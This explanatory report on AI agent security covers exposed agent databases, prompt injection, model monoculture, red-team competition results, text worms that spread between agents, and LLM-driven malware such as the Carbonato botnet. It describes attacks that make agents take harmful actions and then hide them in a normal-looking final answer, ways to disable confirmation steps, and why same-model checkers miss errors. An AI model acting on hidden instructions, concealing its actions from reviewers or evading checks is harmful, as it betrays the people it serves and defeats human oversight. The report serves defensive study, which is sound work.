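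One key can also give access to a whole fleet when a company keeps every agent's credentials in one place. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other, opened in late January 2026. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's code contained a database key visible to any visitor. Exposing the key is normal for the type of database Moltbook used, if the builder also sets rules for what each visitor may read. Moltbook's builder, who said AI had written all the code, had not set those rules.

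The database held 1.5 million tokens, one for each registered agent, and anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. But only about 17,000 people owned the agents, roughly one for every 88, and nothing stopped an owner from registering thousands. The tokens worked only on Moltbook, so an intruder could not use them to control the computers that ran the agents. Intruders could also change posts, which may have been more serious because agents read the posts and could have mistaken a stranger's text for an instruction.

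Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook had closed the last opening by 01:00 the next day. This took four rounds, because fixing one opening led the researchers to another. Moltbook could act quickly because one team controlled the database that every agent used. The OpenAI keys were harder to deal with, because each owner would have to cancel their own at OpenAI.

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, had the opposite problem because it stored its shared key inside every robot. The key protected the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that four models, two four-legged and two humanoid, accepted the same key. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that anyone who knew the key and stood close enough to a robot could take complete control of it.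 NIST, the US standards agency, lists the flaw in its public database under hard-coded keys. The researchers warned that infected robots could pass an intruder's program to others nearby, but they demonstrated only a forced restart.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, and they published their findings on 20 September. Nine days later Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Unitree had to get new firmware onto each robot, whereas Moltbook could protect every agent by changing its own database. In February 2026 a second shared-key problem became public, in the protection of Unitree's firmware updates. According to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the problem appeared to affect everything Unitree then sold, although nobody had publicly shown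 how to make a robot accept a false update.

These robots are closer to the family's camera than to the accounting firm's assistant, and the flaw had nothing to do with AI. But an agent's framework could contain the same mistake, and anyone who found the key in one copy could use it on every other copy.

### Permissions broader than the task

How much an intruder gains from any of these openings depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Each OpenClaw installation has its own token, so one owner's token does not give access to another's agent. But the token gives its holder complete control of that agent, and OpenClaw has no way to issue one with fewer permissions for a less trusted program. OpenClaw's *Security* documentation page says that an agent with permission to send messages can by default send them in any conversation and on any connected service. If the accounting firm connects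 its assistant to both WhatsApp and Slack, a supplier's request on one can lead the assistant to send a message on the other.

MITRE's February 2026 assessment is harsher. It describes single agents with access to every file, to stored credentials and to the network, and with no point at which a person has to approve an action. The analysis of SecurityScorecard's report disputes the last part and finds that OpenClaw asked for confirmation by default before it ran tools. MITRE's own account partly supports this, because it describes an attack in which the intruder turns the confirmation off. A confirmation step evidently existed, but an intruder who controlled the agent could disable it in the settings.

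On 22 February, someone on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. According to VentureBeat, the main attraction was his OpenClaw assistant, which had collected his conversations, the company's production database and the keys to a trading account in unencrypted files. It is unclear how the seller got in, so the case is not evidence against any particular default. But it illustrates CyberDesserts' point about the falling counts, which is that closing a panel removes it from the scans without reducing what the agent behind it can do.

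### Can a better default stop prompt injection?

Makers can fix every default described so far by closing the panel, requiring a login, giving each copy its own key and granting fewer permissions. It is much less clear how they could stop prompt injection. A unique password fixes a camera's shared-password problem, but an agent with ideal settings still has to read email from strangers, and no setting makes its model reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text.

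The consequences can closely resemble a botnet infection. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which an OpenClaw agent read one malicious web page and from then on took new commands from a remote server. This could happen even if the owner had a strong password and a closed panel, because the agent read the page as part of its ordinary work.

The objection is right about the cause, but defaults can still reduce how many strangers can put text in front of the agent. On most chat services, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and does not process the message until the owner approves. This stops strangers from messaging the agent directly, but it does not block text from a web page that the owner asks the agent to summarise.

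Defaults also limit the damage after a hidden instruction has worked. Li and colleagues warn about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and the power to act elsewhere, so removing any one of these by default prevents the worst outcomes. The accounting firm's assistant, for example, could be allowed to read and file invoices but not to send anything or run commands. A malicious email might then make it misfile an invoice, but could not make it send the client list to a stranger. MITRE recommends similar limits, such as blocking powerful tools while an agent works on untrusted text, and separating the part that reads the text from the part that acts.

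These limits make agents harder to use, which is a reason to expect owners to remove them. Li and colleagues trace OpenClaw's worst weaknesses to the features that made it easy for non-technical people to use. None of the eight agent platforms they compared both ran on the owner's machine and had security suited to a large company. Owners who opened a closed panel to reach their assistant by phone will probably also remove a confirmation step that interrupts them twenty times a day.

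Software flaws can also defeat a good default. Until a fix at the end of January 2026, an owner who clicked a malicious link could give an attacker control of an OpenClaw agent, even if the agent accepted connections only from the computer it ran on.

Even when a limit holds, the agent can still do harm within its permissions. If the firm lets its assistant prepare payments, a hidden instruction can make it prepare one to the wrong account. Requiring a person to send the money by default gives the firm a chance to notice, but only if that person checks the account number.

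## Does a shared model give every agent the same weakness?

If an instruction hidden in an email misleads the accounting firm's assistant, the same email may mislead thousands of other assistants that use the same model. This risk is the main security argument against a monoculture, a population whose members share a component and can therefore fail together for the same reason. Both the argument and the best replies to it predate language models.

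### The argument for computer networks

In 2003 seven security specialists made the case against Microsoft, whose Windows system ran on nearly all personal computers. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all computers run the same software, so they have the same flaws.
2. An attacker who finds one flaw does not have to guess what the next computer runs.
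3. An attack can therefore pass from computer to computer out of anyone's control, as the Nimda and Slammer worms had done.
4. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but do little against such an attack, because the spares have the same flaw.
5. The remaining protection is to use more than one kind of computer.

The publisher was a trade association that had argued against Microsoft in antitrust cases, though it said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, added that a common product is a more attractive target. A product's popularity therefore makes an attack more likely and also helps it spread.

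Critics mostly dispute that shared software leads to shared failure. Schneier, one of the original seven, pointed out in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that the Storm worm had infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Many of the others ran the same software, but with different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings.

Mirai used one short list of logins to break into devices from many manufacturers. An attack may likewise work on agents that run on different models, and it may work on only some of the agents that share a model.

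### Why one configuration can be safer

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, convened a workshop in October 2007, when the US Air Force was about to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the results, which depend on the kind of attack.

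- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by the people who set a system up. A monoculture helps against these, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and lock it. If every machine is different, some of them will almost certainly be set up badly.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can choose the weakest of several kinds of machine as a way in.

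The exposed OpenClaw panels were mostly a configuration problem. A company running all those agents from one locked configuration could have prevented it. Prompt injection is closer to a technology attack, because it exploits a weakness in how the model handles text. Birman and Schneider agreed that this class of attack makes sharing dangerous.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) proposes defending against technology attacks by keeping the monoculture and varying it automatically, which it calls "a very sensible defense". Each copy of a program gets a different, random memory layout, so an attack that relies on an exact layout usually crashes the program without gaining control of it. The operator still has only one product to learn and maintain, and can repair every copy with one update.

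Varying how computers arrange their memory does not protect against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction works through the meaning of its words, which memory layout does not change.

A closer equivalent would be for a developer to train several versions of a model and spread them across the fleet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this could work, using mathematical models of programs that sort items into two classes. If an error comes from chance in training, retraining with fresh randomness makes it unlikely that every version has the error. If the training data lack the examples needed to get a case right, every version tends to fail on it, and only more independent data helps. Nobody knows how much of a language model's weakness to hidden instructions comes from chance in training.

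### From operating systems to language models

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan extended the monoculture argument to algorithms in 2021, and other researchers soon applied it to the large models that many products depend on. The argument is now that many agents run on a few models, which were trained on overlapping data by similar methods, and some of which were trained on other models' output. An attack text that works on one agent may therefore work on many. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls the result "monoculture collapse" and lists it among six ways in which groups of agents fail, even when a single organisation controls them all.

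Geer and colleagues' argument about Windows assumed an attack that spread from machine to machine. The argument about agents doesn't depend on that assumption, because an attacker can reach many agents by putting text on a popular web page and waiting for them to read it.

It is unclear whether a text that defeats one agent will also defeat the others. Their failures may be only partly linked, so it helps to work out what effect a partial link would have.

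### What correlation does to a fleet

Suppose an attack compromises each of a fleet's N agents with probability p. If each agent counts as 1 when compromised and 0 otherwise, its count has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The expected number of compromised agents is Np, no matter how closely the failures are linked.

The link affects how far the actual number strays from that average. Let r be the correlation between the counts for any two agents. At r = 0 the failures are independent, and at r = 1 either every agent fails or none does. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

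Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If each of 10,000 agents has a probability p = 0.01 of failing, the expected number of failures is 100, whether or not the failures are correlated. But the standard deviation is about 100 times larger if all the agents fail together than if they fail independently.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation | A pattern that would produce it |
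|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Nearly every attack compromises between 70 and 130 agents |
| 0.01 | 100 | Half of attacks compromise about 200 agents, the rest none |
| 0.1 | 315 | One attack in 11 compromises about 1,090 agents, the rest none |
| 1 | 995 | One attack in 100 compromises all 10,000 agents, the rest none |

The last column shows the simplest pattern that would give each standard deviation, though others could too. A correlation of 0.01 would look negligible in most statistics, but here it makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be for independent agents.

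A larger fleet does not average this out. Dividing the total by N gives the compromised share of the fleet, whose variance is p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second stays at r. At r = 0.1, the standard deviation of the share is about 3% of the fleet, whether the fleet has 10,000 agents or a million.

The accounting firm has one assistant, so its risk is 1% in every row of the table. Correlation matters to those who have to deal with the total, such as a model company, an insurer or a security team that can repair 100 agents in a day but not 10,000. It also matters to outsiders such as Dyn, which Mirai's operators could not have overloaded if they had hijacked the same devices a few at a time over several years.

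The formula holds p fixed, but an operator who changes r by mixing models will usually change p as well. If Freedom to Tinker is right, p rises with a model's popularity because attackers spend more effort on popular models. A carefully prepared shared configuration lowers p.

### Do attacks work on more than one model?

The best public evidence comes from competitions in which people try to mislead agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with several large developers and British and American government institutes. Participants controlled one piece of material that an agent had to read, such as an email or a code file. To win, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

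The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed some of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, 0.5% of attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

Some weaknesses were clearly shared. The researchers identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. They also published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, but failed on every closed model. Since some attacks work across models and others don't, r between models lies somewhere between the extremes.

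Two features of the competition make shared weaknesses look more common than they might otherwise. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, as the researchers acknowledge. A few skilled people also produced a large part of the successes, so some of the resemblance between attacks may come from their individual habits. The success rates are probably also higher than in ordinary use, because participants could read the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to cause.

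An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and successful attacks often transferred between models. The researchers built a test set from attacks that had worked, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tried. Because they selected the attacks for their success, the near-100% figure shows that transferable attacks exist, but not how common they are.

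The 13 models in the newer study date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five further rounds of Gray Swan's competition up to August 2026. The percentages for particular models are out of date, but the finding that attack strategies work across different developers' models may well have lasted longer.

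### How many attacks would it take?

An attacker who wants to compromise most of a mixed fleet can use several attacks, so the number of attacks needed is a better guide to how far the models share weaknesses than one model's success rate or one attack's transfer rate. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score based on this number. The score is the smallest number of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. For a pool of eight models, the score is 1/8 if one attack defeats them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

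Finding the minimum number of attacks takes too long for large models, so the researchers estimate it. They search for one attack that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have defeated enough. The estimate can be too high because the search may miss a better attack.

The first test of the measure used small programs that recognise handwritten digits. As expected, a pool with varied designs and training scored higher than a pool of near-identical programs. Next, 20 varied programs were trained on the answers of a single "teacher" program. Far fewer attacks were then needed to defeat the pool. Testing each program on its own would have missed this change, because each remained about as hard to defeat as before.

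Distillation, or training one model on the output of another, is also common among language models. The researchers measured two pools of freely downloadable models before distillation, after training on DeepSeek-R1's output, and after further training on Claude Opus's output. The attacks were attempts to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

| Pool | Attacks needed to defeat every model, before | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus |
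|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Even at the start, the attacker needed fewer attacks than there were models. After both rounds of training, fewer than two attacks on average were enough for all six models in the smaller pool. The score for the eight models from five developers fell less, but it still dropped by about 29%. A buyer who chose models from different developers might not know that they had learned from the same teacher model.

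Part of the fall may simply come from training that makes models less inclined to refuse, because a model that answers a harmful request with no attack counts as already defeated. In a separate pool of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the score for defeating 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%. Some of the loss in that pool therefore came from shared weakness, but they did not report this comparison for the two pools in the table.

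These were chat requests to models whose weights the attacker held, which is easier than attacking an agent on a hosted model through an email. The study also doesn't cover agents that share the same model. For those, r starts at 1, because identical weights that receive identical text will produce the same answer unless the service adds randomness. Different instructions, memories and tools then lower r, as different firewalls did for the Storm worm. None of these experiments measured how much they lower it in a deployed fleet.

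### Would more providers help?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, doubt that a shared model gives every agent the same weakness. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that responded correctly to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

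More capable models were more alike in their leftover behaviour, but coming from the same provider made no significant difference. When the researchers averaged several models' decisions, the variance never fell below about 0.010, roughly half the 0.021 for a single model. With eight independent models, it would have fallen to about 0.003. The researchers' formula for this floor is the one given above for the compromised share of a fleet, with trading errors in place of break-ins.

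The paper then describes a simulated market in which traders run by language models kept the price close to the true value when their information was sound, and adding more of these traders brought it closer. When all of them received the same false commentary, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with traders who bought and sold at random.

The evidence only weakly supports the conclusion that providers don't matter. With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of sharing a provider. Each run of the simulated market also used only one model alongside the random traders, so no run combined models from different providers. Finally, the study shows that capable models can err together in trading decisions, but not that they fall for the same hidden instructions.

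The false commentary may be the more useful result for agents. Those traders failed together because they had all read the same thing. Agents spread across four providers can still fail together for that reason if the operator connects them all to one document store or installs the same plugin in each. The malicious skills on ClawHub were a shared cause of this kind.

A more basic objection is that correlated failure may not be as bad as it sounds. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes this case, mainly for hiring. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that raised the worry about algorithms. The 2026 paper argues that the same number of people go without work when every employer uses one algorithm, because the number of jobs stays the same. This is a reply to critics who fear that the people a shared algorithm ranks badly will never find work. With three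 candidates, two jobs and no information about the algorithms, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the two firms share an algorithm or not. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove.

The first point resembles the fact that Np does not depend on r. If an average of 100 agents fail either way, and each failure does the same harm, a monoculture does no more harm on average. But security has no equivalent of the fixed number of jobs, so an attack that works on one more agent does not spare another. An attacker who controls 10,000 agents can also do things that are impossible with 100.

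Hedden and Raghavan also concede that if every available algorithm is severely biased against some group, using a single one guarantees that some group loses everything, while a mixture may leave each group a chance. Security looks more like this case, since every model in Gray Swan's competition had weaknesses that someone found. If a whole fleet runs on one model, every agent is exposed to the attacks that defeat it, while a mixed fleet may lose only some of its agents.

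### What mixing models would cost

An operator with several models has to test each one, write instructions that work on all of them, and repeat the work whenever one changes. Schneier raised the same objection to companies running half their computers on Windows and half on Linux. He thought one system that experts had locked down was far safer than two that less expert staff had set up, and that two kinds were "little better than one" in any case. Bradner (2004) calculated that ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about 10% of an organisation exposed to any one flaw, but noted that it would be hard to find more than three. There are more language models than that, but the work on distillation suggests that some models with different names are related.

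The larger drawback may be that the second model is weaker. We can use the highest and lowest success rates from Gray Swan's competition as rough values of p, and assume that an attack defeats either all the agents on a model or none, and that the two models fail independently.

| Fleet of 10,000 agents | Expected failures | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
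| All on a model with p = 0.5% | 50 | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Half on that model, half on one with p = 8.5% | 450 | 9% | 1 in 2,350 |
| Half on each of two models with p = 0.5% | 50 | 1% | 1 in 40,000 |

Adding the weak model makes total loss much rarer, but it multiplies the expected failures by nine and makes losing half the fleet about 18 times as likely. Adding an equally strong model has much smaller drawbacks. Capability was a poor guide to robustness in both competitions, so an operator would have to test for robustness directly to find such a model. If the two models share weaknesses, the advantage in the last column shrinks.

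If the agents trust one another, even the pair of strong models may be a bad choice, because an attacker who needs to compromise only one agent can target whichever model is easier to mislead at the time.

An agent can also run each decision through several models and act only if most of them agree. Hedden and Raghavan show that a single system built from many algorithms can match or beat those algorithms used separately, though they are unsure whether such a system is practical. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested the idea on software. Coding agents wrote 48 programs from one specification, and each program was run on a million inputs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that used the majority answer failed on 131.

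That gain is real, but much smaller than independent failures would have brought. If programs that each failed on 387 inputs in a million had failed independently, two out of three would have been wrong on the same input less than once in a million. Nearly all of the 131 remaining failures were therefore shared. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which no choice of model would have fixed. Voting also means paying for three models at every step an agent takes.

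The operator bears most of these costs, while much of the benefit goes to others. If the accounting firm chooses an unpopular model, it makes the world's agents more varied, but the firm itself benefits only if attackers ignore that model. Ross and colleagues see this as a collective action problem, because each buyer has a reason to choose the most capable model even if everyone would be safer with a mixture.

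### Permissions and independent checks

Birman and Schneider's defence against trust attacks was to give each program only the access its task requires. This does not change r. An attack may still mislead all 10,000 agents, but if only 500 of them can send money, it can steal through at most 500. The limit holds even for attacks not yet invented, and the operator does not need to know which models share a weakness. Splitting one powerful agent into several narrow ones improves safety more than running several equally powerful agents on different models, provided that the narrow agents cannot simply give each other orders.

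Checking an agent's actions can reduce successful attacks, but only if the checker doesn't fail in the same cases as the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the mathematics for software that one model writes and another inspects, and it applies equally to an agent and its checker. The chance that a bad action gets through is the product of the chance that the agent is misled and the chance that the checker misses a bad action, plus the covariance between the two failures.

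Suppose hidden instructions mislead the firm's assistant in 1% of cases and a checker generally misses 10% of bad actions. If the two fail independently, one bad action gets past the checker in every 1,000 cases. But if the checker runs on the same model and misses 80% of the mistakes that model tends to make, eight in every 1,000 cases do. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere, which gives 8 here. For the same reasons as in a mixed fleet, a different vendor's name on the checker is weak evidence that it fails independently.

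Checks that use no language model are more promising. The firm's payment program could refuse any account number missing from its list of approved suppliers. The wording of an email cannot change the result of comparing two numbers, so this check does not share the model's weakness. However, it would not catch a wrong amount paid to an approved supplier, and it does not help when a real supplier changes banks.

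A rule can also be a shared weakness, because a flaw in a check exposes every copy of the framework that contains it. This happened with the OpenClaw flaw that let a malicious link bypass a closed panel. But a rule of a few lines is much easier to test thoroughly than a model.

People can catch some of what rules miss, depending on how they check. In Gray Swan's competition, a successful attack usually had to leave the agent's final answer looking normal, so a bookkeeper who reads only the assistant's summary would approve the payment. A person who sees the machine's answer first also tends to adopt its assumptions, which Ghanem treats as another loss of independence. The bookkeeper's check is better if she looks up the supplier's account number in the firm's own records before opening the payment the assistant prepared.

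## Can a compromise spread from one agent to another?

An email that misleads the accounting firm's assistant harms one office. But if the assistant forwards the hidden instruction to the firm's suppliers, and their assistants obey it and forward it too, a single email could reach thousands of businesses. Researchers have built such worms in laboratories. Criminals have also begun to use agents in attacks that spread, but in the two clearest cases from autumn 2026, the agents did not infect each other.

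### Shared weakness, contagion and malware

Agents that share a weakness can each be hit by the same attack separately. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a stock market with 400 agents that traded the way real language models had in tests. One fake headline made the agents sell everything at once, and the market crashed in every run. No agent had passed the headline to another, so isolating one of them would not have protected the rest. The malicious skills on ClawHub also reached each agent separately, when its owner installed them.

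A compromised agent can also send a message that other agents mistake for an instruction, and some of them send it on. This is a text-based worm, and it is the only one of these events in which agents infect other agents.

An attacker can also use an agent as a tool. Ordinary malware breaks into computers through software flaws or missing logins, and a language model helps plan or carry out the attack. The victims need not run any agents. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish their malware, which uses a model to attack, from text worms, which mainly target models.

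Each kind of spread calls for a different response. Removing the headline or the skill protects every agent that has not yet encountered it. A text worm keeps spreading after its first message is removed, so defenders have to stop agents from accepting it and passing it on. To stop malware, they have to repair the infected computers and close the openings it uses.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe contagion with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new victims that each existing victim infects. For a worm that passes between agents, a simple version is:

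R = contacts per day × chance that a contact accepts × days until cleanup

As an invented example, suppose a compromised agent contacts 20 others a day, each accepts the harmful message 2% of the time, and owners take 5 days to clean up. Each compromised agent then compromises an average of 20 × 0.02 × 5 = 2 others, so R is 2. The first agent's two victims compromise four more, and the tenth round adds 1,024.

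If owners clean up in 2 days, R is 0.8. An outbreak that starts with 100 agents then adds 80, then 64, and dies out after reaching about 500 in total. Outbreaks shrink when R is below 1, which in this example requires cleanup in less than 2.5 days. Halving the contacts or the chance of acceptance would lower R just as much as halving the cleanup time.

How fast an outbreak grows depends on both R and how long each round takes. If owners clean up compromised agents at a steady rate, after five days on average, the outbreak with R = 2 doubles about every three and a half days. At its fastest, Mirai doubled every 76 minutes.

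The formula assumes that nearly every agent is still vulnerable, which is true only early in an outbreak. It also assumes even mixing, meaning that all agents have about the same number of contacts and are equally likely to interact with any other agent.

### Agents with many contacts

Real agents probably don't mix evenly. In a large fleet, 99 of every 100 agents might have 15 contacts a day, while the hundredth works in busy shared channels and has 515. The average is still 20, so the simple formula gives R = 0.8 with cleanup in 2 days.

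That answer is far too low if the busy agents receive as many messages as they send. Of every 2,000 contacts, 515 reach a busy agent, so about a quarter of newly infected agents are busy ones. Each of those then contacts 515 others. The average newly infected agent has about 144 contacts a day, so R is 144 × 0.02 × 2, or about 5.8. In general, the formula should use the average of the squared number of contacts, divided by the average number of contacts, in place of the average number alone.

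By the same arithmetic, protecting the busy agents would help most. If the operator makes only those agents immune, an ordinary agent has about 11 contacts a day with others that can still catch the worm. R falls to about 0.45, although 99% of the fleet is as vulnerable as before.

A shared channel can have the same effect as a busy agent, because every agent in it reads each message. Using published success rates for prompt injection, Wang and Saxena calculate that a channel with ten readers is enough for one compromised agent to start an outbreak, even if the agents use the leading model that best resisted hidden instructions in one benchmark. Moltbook, where agents read each other's posts, was a channel of this kind with far more readers.

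### Text worms in the laboratory

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented the first well-known text worm, Morris II, in 2024. It was named after a 1988 internet worm and spread between AI assistants that handled email. Two 2026 papers, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues) and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang), tested complete agent frameworks, which keep files and memory between jobs. The table also includes Guan and colleagues' malware, which attacks computers.

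| Study | Setting | Size of test | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (2024) | Simplified email assistants | One step from assistant to assistant | A text copied itself to another assistant |
| Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) | OpenClaw on an isolated network | Five models, 2,250 trials | 63% of trials succeeded, and some chains reached five steps |
| Zha and Wang (May 2026) | Three unnamed open-source frameworks | Two models | Chains of three agents, within each framework and between frameworks |
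| Guan and colleagues (2026) | Isolated network of ordinary computers and IoT devices | 33 machines, 15 runs of seven days | On average, 20.4 machines ended up running a copy |

Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the compromise survived a restart, made the agent do something harmful, and led it to try to infect others. With up to three attempts on each agent, the worm's success rate ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5. The average across the five models was about 46% on the first attempt alone, so the chance of acceptance in the formula depends partly on how many times a compromised agent can try again.

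The worm also weakened as it spread when each agent had to rewrite the message. The message's meaning drifted, and those chains averaged three steps. However, Zha and Wang found that rewording and summarising do not reliably stop a text worm.

The high success rates come with qualifications. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the agents had little else to read and nobody watched the conversation, and the researchers expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly. None of their five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both are small, old models by the standards of late 2026. Neither paper shows how the best current models would do.

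The choice of framework also mattered. On Hermes Agent, a free framework from Nous Research, an adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% in the closest comparable test on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans plugins and loads them only when needed, and both features hindered the worm without stopping it.

Zhang and colleagues also put R at between 2.0 and 4.2, multiplying each model's success rate by an assumed five contacts. This counts new infections in only one round of contact, although a compromised agent can keep infecting others until it is cleaned. When they allowed for owners cleaning 5% of compromised agents in each round, their R rose to between 21 and 32. From this they projected that a worm would take over about 95% of a network of 40,000 OpenClaw agents.

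That outbreak comes from a calculation that assumes agents mix evenly, and nobody has observed one like it. Most people's assistants may have no regular contact with other agents. At a success rate of 63%, an infected agent that met one other agent every ten rounds would infect 0.063 agents per round, and with the same 5% cleanup, R would be only a little above 1. The contact rate therefore matters as much as anything measured in the laboratory, and there is the least evidence about it.

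### Malware with its own language model

Guan and colleagues tested whether malware could use a language model to work out a different attack for each computer. The malware used a freely downloadable model from 2025 that fits on one powerful graphics chip. Because it could run this model on computers it had taken over, no model company could have cut it off.

In an average run, the malware correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives 73.8% instead of 70%, apparently because it divides 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses rather than by the 33 machines.

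The malware relied more on persistence than skill. Its attempts to exploit a weakness it had correctly identified succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies could try the same machine again. It also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training ended, after looking up the published descriptions. A worm like Mirai, by contrast, can use only the logins and flaws that its operators have built in.

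The malware spread slowly, however. The number of infected machines at first rose at a steady rate instead of doubling, and the malware took about five days to reach half the network. It needed hundreds of model responses for each target. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and better models to speed up the spread.

The network was also unusually easy to attack. The researchers put at least one known weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. To run several experiments in parallel, they supplied the model from a shared pool of chips, so the main runs did not test whether the malware could set up its own model. In a separate test, it did so in 69% of 32 attempts. The study shows that such malware can sustain itself, but its 62% figure can't be applied to an ordinary company's network.

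### Carbonato

Carbonato is a real botnet that installs an agent on every server it takes over. *CARBONATO*, published by the security company ThreatDown on 22 September 2026, explains that researchers found the botnet because its operators had left their own software store open to the internet without a login. The botnet breaks into servers whose owners made a similar mistake by leaving the controls of Docker, a program for running containers, open to anyone.

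Carbonato spreads through a conventional script that searches nearby networks for more open servers and infects them, much as Mirai's program did with cameras. On each server, the script installs an unmodified copy of Hermes Agent, the framework that Zhang and colleagues used in their second test. The operators replaced only the file that describes the agent's role, so the framework's own code would look normal to an investigator. Carbonato did not exploit any weakness in Hermes.

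According to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026), human operators send tasks to the agents through the messaging app Telegram, a model turns each task into commands, and the agent runs them and reports back. The agents mainly save the operators from writing commands themselves. Their instructions prioritize keys to AI services and other credentials. Carbonato spreads without human help, but its agents wait for orders and play no part in the spreading.

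Other attackers have kept varying degrees of control over their AI tools. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations with AI tools, with a person approving the tools' work. In an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance, which the security company Hunt.io reported in July, Hermes Agent ran unattended and the attackers got into several systems. People had still chosen the ministry and written scripts specifically for it.

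### An agent that looked for exposed models

The attacker's agent in the October 2026 case was meant to run with less supervision. The security company Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. During the summer, the agent connected to the decoy and sent it a complete set of instructions to carry out. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent was to find targets, break into them, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners, and reinfect machines it had lost. It was allowed to take up to 100,000 actions without asking a person.

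The human operators had written those instructions, supplied about 74 tools and set the goals, and apparently meant to leave the agent alone after that. The decoy recorded the instructions without running any of the tools, so the capture is evidence of what the operators wanted, but not that the agent could have done it. Symantec also logged more than 127,000 requests to the decoy, but these don't measure how far this agent had spread, because they came from tens of thousands of addresses and most were searches or attempts to use stolen keys.

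Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, adds that a second request arrived a day later with a script to install mining software. The script seems to have been meant for camera servers, so at least one target was similar to the video recorders that Mirai infected.

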